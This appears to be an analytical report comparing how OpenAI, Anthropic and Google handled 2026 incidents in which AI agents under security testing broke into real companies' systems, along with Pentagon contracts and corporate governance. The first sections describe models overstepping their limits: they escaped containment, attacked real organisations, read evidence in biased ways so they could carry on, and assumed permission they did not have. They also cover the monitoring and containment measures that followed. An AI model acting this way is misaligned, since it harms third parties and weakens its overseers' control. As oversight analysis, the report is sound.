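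OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and cut its research systems off from most of the internet. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. OpenAI says the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The most relevant change is that OpenAI is writing rules on who can pause a test, who can approve a restart, and which kinds of behaviour staff must report to senior people. Staff saw the June alert and let the test continue, so better monitoring alone would not have fixed the problem.

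Another agent escaped in September, so the new containment was not good enough, but OpenAI's pause afterwards was far more cautious than its response in June.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and found three incidents the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could therefore probably have kept the intrusions secret for much longer, which makes its disclosure more impressive than OpenAI's.

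Anthropic's detection was worse, though. OpenAI identified its agents' role nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic missed its earliest incident for about seven months, and found it only while preparing material for METR, in a set of records that its first search had overlooked.

At first, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought they had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It also listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of which made Anthropic look better.

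By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and blamed two kinds of misaligned behaviour as well as the faulty test set-up. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The other was recklessness, in which a model persisted with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

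Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the tests from points in the original records and changing the evidence the model saw. Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that it did not, the model went ahead much less often.

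In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models still took severely harmful actions, but less often. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Anthropic probably already had the record of the incident when it released Mythos 5 on 9 June, because it normally runs such tests before a release. But it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, so it may have decided to release the model before anyone had looked at this one. Its other pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe.

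Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. Outside testers must now check that a test environment is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits and monitor it while it works. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but in that effort it had overlooked tests run by other companies.

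Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four it had disclosed. It also signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to its records and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

### The case at the AI Security Institute

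AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so this was not an escape. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour and published an account a week later.

AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous, because most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan. AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

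AISI accepted some of the blame, because it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and errors in some of its instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. This was early evidence against Anthropic's first explanation, because a mistake about internet access could not account for what Mythos 5 did here. Anthropic said in September that it still planned to assess these records.

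### Google's seven weeks of silence

Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* that Google decided the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal's story.

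Google said that it had made sure the three companies knew about the intrusions, that the intrusions had caused no damage and that it did not consider them a case of misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems and stopped when it recognised that the companies were real (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

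Google could therefore reasonably argue that its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, but that doesn't justify its silence. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all published accounts, and Anthropic had asked other developers to search their own records. Three more cases from the same testing company would have helped outsiders understand how common the problem was.

Google's view that Gemini was not misaligned also needs more support. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack too, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, so Anthropic concluded that the first stop might have been luck. Google has not published a comparable experiment, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini would reliably stop.

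Irregular shares the responsibility. A person familiar with the tests told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. But the developers chose to have their models tested with some protections switched off, and they could have checked the arrangements themselves.

### What the oversight bodies did

As far as is known, outsiders did more than any board to bring these incidents to light. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, Irregular told Google what had happened, and a newspaper told the public.

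OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest role on record. Besides overseeing the investigation, it was getting regular briefings on the new restrictions in July, according to the company. In August, OpenAI said the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the remedies. OpenAI has not said what, if anything, the committee demanded, rejected or changed.

It is still unknown whether the committee heard about the early warnings, but if the leaders of incident response did not understand the warnings, they probably told the committee nothing useful. The committee's power to halt work is of little use in an emergency if it learns of the emergency at the same time as the public.

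There is even less evidence about Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic did not mention either in its accounts of 30 July and 31 August. The trustees may have asked for the METR investigation or questioned the company's first explanation, but managers may equally have acted on their own. One of the trust's four seats on the board was empty throughout.

Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering, made Google's public statements. Nobody has said whether Alphabet's board, its Risk and Compliance Committee or Google DeepMind's safety councils discussed the intrusions. It is also unclear who decided not to disclose them. An independent director might have objected to that decision, but only if someone had told the board about it.

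None of the three developers has provided evidence that its oversight body changed the response. Boards rarely publish their discussions, so any of these bodies may have done more than outsiders know.

### The European Commission's inquiries

Alongside California's investigation of OpenAI, the Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the office had thought the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

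Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the office could open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The proceedings would be the first formal cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

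*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The companies could rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing. That argument looks stronger for OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never intended to release, than for Mythos 5. Once Anthropic had started selling Mythos 5, it would be odd to treat it as research alone.

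Reports of the inquiry name only OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has also questioned Google. Google's incidents were smaller and became public later, which may justify leaving it out. But if the Commission pursues only the two companies that published detailed accounts, a developer that later finds a similar intrusion in its records will have a reason to disclose as little as Google did.

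## How did each respond when the military asked for its models?

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused and lost its Pentagon business. OpenAI and Google accepted. OpenAI got some contractual limits and kept control of its safety systems, while Google's limits appear to be statements of intent that the Pentagon doesn't have to follow.

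### Earlier limits

Google once had the strictest public position of the three. It worked on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in 2018 and several resigned, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. DeepMind had obtained its own ban on military work when Google bought it in 2014. Google removed its pledge in February 2025.

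OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024.

Anthropic sold Claude to defence customers but limited what they could do with it. Claude reached the military's classified networks through the software company Palantir. Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never permitted mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Lawfare reports. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. In early March 2026, Claude was still the only one of these companies' models running on classified networks, according to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

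In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", to brief officials on new AI, and to forecast its risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were therefore already military suppliers before the 2026 dispute, which was about the terms.

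### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. A source told Axios that the wording hardly mattered for unclassified office work (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). It mattered much more on classified networks, where the military handles intelligence and plans operations.

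Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop these limits. According to the blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, officials also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the label implied that Claude was too risky for the military to use, while invoking the Act implied that it was too useful to lose.

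Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. The government normally uses that label for suppliers linked to opponents such as China, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

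Anthropic's direct loss was small, since the contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than two days of the company's average revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The larger risk was that defence contractors and other customers would also stop using Claude.

Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. Using Claude to suggest targets doesn't necessarily break Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons, because people may still decide whether to attack. But Amodei's answer shows that a supplier may know little about how its model is used on a classified network, whatever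 its contract prohibits.

The 180 days ran out on 2 September. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expected to move the rest by October. Replacing a widely used system takes time, but six months of wartime use makes it harder to believe that Claude was an urgent danger.

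### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its classified-use agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's red lines, so many people thought it was taking advantage of a competitor's trouble. Some employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

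On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. Mills reported that the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. Employees and customers therefore probably influenced the terms, though they did not stop the deal.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not get the supply-chain label. That was fair to a competitor, but OpenAI could have helped Anthropic more by waiting to sign, because its agreement gave the Pentagon a replacement for Anthropic on the day of the deadline.

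### Google's agreement and the staff letter

In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

On 27 April more than 580 Google employees published a letter urging Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They included senior DeepMind researchers and more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Their main argument was that Google cannot monitor its models on classified networks that have no connection to the outside world, so it would have to trust the Pentagon not to use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

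*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Google signed at 4 p.m. that day. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, and that many colleagues still didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them. An internal memo said Google "proudly" works with the military.

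Google staff had less power than in 2018. The company could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and layoffs had made employees easier to replace. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had also shut down many of the internal mailing lists where staff had organised. The deal led to Alex Turner's resignation and the union drive in London.

Anthropic's staff are not known to have protested against their company's refusal. DW reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

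### What the contracts allow

None of the full contracts is public. The table compares the excerpts OpenAI has published, the terms Anthropic refused to drop, and press reports of Google's deal.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No such clause in its original contract | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Prohibited | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
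| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | Mass surveillance prohibited | The model "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Control of safeguards | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Unclear | Google must adjust its safety settings if the government asks |

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. The claim is partly true. OpenAI runs the model on its own cloud service, can update the filters that block forbidden uses, and has security-cleared staff working with the military. These measures could help OpenAI detect a violation, which a written ban alone can't do.

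OpenAI's rule on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's, because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The main such rule is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI says its contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Outsiders can't confirm this, because the published excerpt dates the directive in a sentence about testing but not in the sentence about human control. OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need the model on board. Keeping the model in the cloud does make some uses impractical, but it could still choose targets for a weapon with a data connection.

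The March changes made OpenAI's limits on surveillance much stronger. American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* had found nothing in OpenAI's contract to prevent this, but the new wording explicitly covers bought data. It still prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves some room for argument about data on Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

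Google's deal appears to be the most permissive. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that it lacks even the partial surveillance guarantee in OpenAI's contract, and that Google would have to remove a safeguard that blocked something lawful. Bullock also warned that other parts of OpenAI's contract could undermine the terms OpenAI has published. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, publicly called the restrictions in Google's deal "meaningless weasel words", Nolan reports. Google says it still holds that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

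One of those unpublished parts is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government released a contract document calling for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon supports OpenAI's denial, but the government released the February agreement with the corresponding section, which would settle the question, blacked out.

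### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth invoked two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

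The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s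 Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

Anthropic therefore remains shut out of Pentagon work. When the two courts' early rulings split the same way in April, MeriTalk explained that contractors could use Claude for other customers but not for the Pentagon, and other government agencies could still work with Anthropic.

### Who made the decisions?

Amodei and Altman negotiated or announced their companies' decisions and defended them in public. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the company's Pentagon deal to employees, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). Google has not said who approved the deal.

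No oversight body is known to have reviewed any of the three decisions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its Safety and Security Committee had a say in the contract. The committee had good reason to examine it, since the deal depends on safeguards that OpenAI promised to maintain. One of its members in 2025, Paul Nakasone, used to run US Cyber Command, which has its own $3.5 million contract with OpenAI, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. He knows far more about military computing than most directors, but he is hardly a detached judge of whether to sell to the Pentagon.

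There is no public evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust advised Amodei, though it may have done so privately. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council may have checked the deal against Google's AI Principles, but the principles no longer contained the pledge that would have given the council the clearest reason to object.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered the uses that worried the company. The administration also accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). This complaint has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's chief executive. Commanders also need to know that a supplier won't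 withdraw a tool during an operation. Some critics of the industry share part of this concern, including Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility.

This argument is weaker when elected lawmakers have not set limits. In April Congress was far from passing rules on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Pentagon policy is the main restriction on autonomous weapons, so the department that wants to use them also writes the rules. On surveillance, according to techyes, Amodei argued that powerful AI can automatically combine scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A law that lets officials buy such data can therefore allow far more intrusion than it did when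 people had to analyse the data.

Suppliers may also know better than their customers when a product is unsuitable. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said Google had not specifically trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the government from setting its own policy, because the Pentagon could buy from another supplier and did so within a day. The Pentagon was entitled to end a contract whose terms it disliked, but it is much harder to justify restricting what other contractors may use because one supplier refused. If companies expect that kind of punishment, they may agree to uses they think are unsafe, and the military will lose a useful source of warnings.

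But OpenAI replaced Anthropic quickly, which also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. Private contracts are a poor substitute for law, because each company negotiates different terms and the public sees only parts of them. Congress could set the same limits for every supplier. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule", which would give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision before approving it.

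## Do differences in people, mission and ownership explain differences in conduct?

Legal structure is consistent with the companies' record on dangerous models and break-ins, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic gave opposite answers to the Pentagon's demand. Differences between their leaders explain that better, though a leader's views matter only if the leader has the power to act on them.

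### How outsiders rate the three

The newest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The overall score is the average of the six grades, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A is worth 4.0.

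| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | C | B | C- |
| Information sharing | B- | B+ | B- |
| Overall | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic had the best score in every area of the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. OpenAI has since narrowly overtaken Anthropic on risk assessment, because it runs a broader set of tests and works with more outside testers. Meta came fourth in 2026 with a score of 1.32, so the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is slightly larger than the one between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

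The scores are imperfect evidence on whether structure affects conduct, because the panel also graded each company's legal structure. Leaving out governance and averaging the other five letter grades shrinks Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind by about a quarter, but the companies stay in the same order. The panel also had no evidence on the model break-ins or OpenAI's Astra, which became public after 3 June.

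The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute relies mostly on public documents and a survey, and it has to assume that official reports are true. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one for answering the institute's survey and one for endorsing a call it organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. A company that works carefully but says little will score badly. Oddly, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, the one developer of the three that had refused the Pentagon's terms. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

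SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify risks, set thresholds, reduce risks and assign responsibility. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and rated none of them better than "weak". It updated its ratings in July 2026. SaferAI marks companies down for vagueness. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that it cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

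Scoring companies on their documents can also reward oversight that has little effect in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 75% on one measure of oversight because its policy stated that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would receive reports and be consulted on changes. Such a policy doesn't show whether the trustees ever object to a report.

None of the three developers appears to have published a detailed objection to the 2026 index. In July 2025, Google DeepMind complained that the ratings by SaferAI and the institute left out some of its safety work. The complaint has some merit, because the institute counts 40 technical safety publications from Google DeepMind between 2023 and May 2026, compared with 46 from Anthropic and 28 from OpenAI, but this research is only one of 37 indicators.

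### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what one would expect if each explanation were the only one that mattered.

| Explanation | Dangerous models | Break-ins by their own models | The Pentagon's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | OpenAI and Anthropic hold back more than Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic report sooner than Google | OpenAI and Anthropic resist, Google accepts |
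| People in charge | Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over its direction, holds back most | Anthropic is the most open | Anthropic resists most |
| Commercial position | Google DeepMind holds back most, because it can afford to | Anthropic is the most open, because businesses pay it for reliability | All give similar answers, because the contracts are small |
| Outside law and pressure | All behave alike under the same rules | Each reports once outsiders know | All accept |

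### Legal structure

The first two predictions fit fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model in 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Google DeepMind is not known to have done so. Both also disclosed their first break-ins within a week of discovering them, while Google took about seven weeks. But Google DeepMind may have had no comparable model to hold back, because Gemini trailed its rivals in programming, which is closely related to hacking.

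The third prediction fails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and each has a body meant to protect its mission, yet OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Google, an ordinary corporation, also accepted. OpenAI's directors even have a stricter legal duty on safety than Anthropic's.

The caution is also hard to attribute to the companies' structures. There is no public evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked Anthropic to restrict Mythos, or that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee asked the company to delay Astra. Managers may drop plans they expect an oversight body to reject, but outsiders would never learn about those plans.

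The other companies in the 2026 index are further evidence against a simple structural explanation. Seven of the nine are now ordinary for-profit companies, and their scores range from 2.01 for Google DeepMind to 0.33 for the French developer Mistral. That range is much wider than the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A July 2026 judgment sharpened the legal difference. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) cites, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of traditional corporations, unlike those of public benefit corporations, must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, but its directors could probably still defend delaying a dangerous model, because a disaster would cost shareholders far more than the delay.

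### The people in charge

Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from people who changed companies. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark were at OpenAI when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and at Anthropic when it restricted Mythos in 2026. The decisions were similar, though OpenAI was then a nonprofit and Anthropic had billions of dollars from investors.

But strong views about safety don't guarantee caution. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's leaders dropped the company's general promise to pause. Two days later, they defended another difficult commitment by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

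Google DeepMind is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted a gap between Demis Hassabis's public messages on safety and Google's political conduct, and called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis never had the final say over Google's policy. Google's silence about its break-ins began while he ran the lab and continued under Koray Kavukcuoglu, and it is unclear whether either had a say in it.

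Ownership therefore seems to matter partly because it determines whose views count. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon without worrying that Amazon or Google would vote him out. Altman and Pichai were also fairly unlikely to be removed by outside shareholders, but they chose differently.

Explaining a company's conduct by its leaders' views can easily become circular, as when someone infers from Anthropic's caution that its leaders care most about safety, then uses that concern to explain the caution. Signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are a measure of people's views that doesn't depend on the company's conduct. They suggest only a small difference between Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's, but they are better evidence of employees' views than of leaders' views.

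### Commercial position

Gadinis argues that Anthropic's caution is also its business model. Its largest customers include banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want a predictable model, and it has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. Elon Musk's xAI, by contrast, relies heavily on advertising, so it earns more if people spend longer with its chatbot, and they may spend longer with a less restrained one. Gadinis's argument fits Anthropic's openness about its break-ins, since a bank would probably forgive a disclosed failure more easily than a hidden one.

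The prediction about wealth fits the evidence less well. Anthropic and OpenAI need the money from share listings to build larger models, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. Google can fund its own, but only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have delayed a model for safety reasons.

Money also explains little about the Pentagon dispute, because all three had contracts with the same limit of $200 million. OpenAI plausibly wanted the administration's favour, and Anthropic a reputation for principle. But if caution counts as marketing and speed counts as chasing revenue, no conduct could be evidence against commercial motives. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critique suggesting that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Anthropic's dropped promise to pause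 supports this view, but its refusal in the Pentagon dispute counts against it, because the company risked losing defence contractors as customers too.

### Outside law and pressure

Outside pressure best explains the similarities in the three companies' conduct. All three published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. All three also weakened earlier commitments to pause, and the Future of Life Institute lists them among companies that moved away from bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Because their structures differ so much and they moved in the same direction at about the same time, competition and government demand are more likely causes than anything in their charters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting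 replacement.

A government can also overrule a developer. The institute reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, days after its June release, because the US Commerce Department ordered it to, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These interruptions are therefore poor evidence of either company's own caution.

Pressure explains the differences less well. Hugging Face had already reported the attack on its systems when OpenAI admitted responsibility, and Google spoke only after a newspaper report. But Anthropic disclosed intrusions that the victims it had reached hadn't noticed. And when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", one company refused and two accepted.

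Courts may eventually make the companies' structures matter less. In slides for a law class, Gadinis (2026) explains that Delaware boards must monitor "mission-critical" risks to the business. If a court found an AI product's design unreasonably dangerous, directors could no longer treat its safety as an ordinary business risk. The duty to monitor it would apply to Alphabet's board as well as to the boards of public benefit corporations.

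### Can a mission-protecting structure withstand the profit motive?

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, wrote soon after OpenAI's 2023 crisis that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI developers need so much investment. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call this the standard critique and collect several versions of it. In one, venture capitalists who invest in stages can threaten to withhold the next payment. In others, a founder may be too valuable to overrule, or employees paid in shares may care more about profit than about the mission. On this view, the people appointed to protect the mission will do too little to protect it.

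Many who accept the critique conclude that governments have to act. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reported a Harvard expert's opinion that public governance of catastrophic AI risks was inevitable. Strine (2025) also stresses that outside regulation remains important, while considering how boards could adapt.

Fried and Reiter raise the opposite worry, that mission guardians may do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies set up an independent board to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision harmed investors, as Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. It also backfired, because Unilever then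 gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The paper treats Altman's dismissal as a second failure of this kind, because it nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and because safety-minded researchers then left. OpenAI fits the pattern less well than Ben & Jerry's, because the outside review did not find that safety was the reason for the dismissal, and the later restructuring explicitly authorized a committee to halt releases, which the old directors might have welcomed.

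Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's design was less risky for investors, because a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust. Gioino (2026) reported on their paper in June, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The terms published in October make that power look much weaker, because ordinary shareholders can't use it while the founders are in control.

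Defenders of these structures reply that the structures change who can block a decision at a critical moment. If a structure is meant for rare emergencies, years of ordinary decisions are a poor test of it. Morley and colleagues, who helped design Anthropic's trust, wrote that AI developers did not yet face the laws and norms that constrain makers of other powerful technologies, so the company's founders wanted a legal commitment of their own.

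The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Tallarita's argument is about steady pressure over many years and the reply is about a few decisions. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a model to be delayed and apparently met no resistance, but the company's board could not make Altman's dismissal last. Legal authority to say no seems to work best when staff and investors don't lose enough to fight back, but unfortunately they would lose a lot if a very profitable and very dangerous model were stopped.

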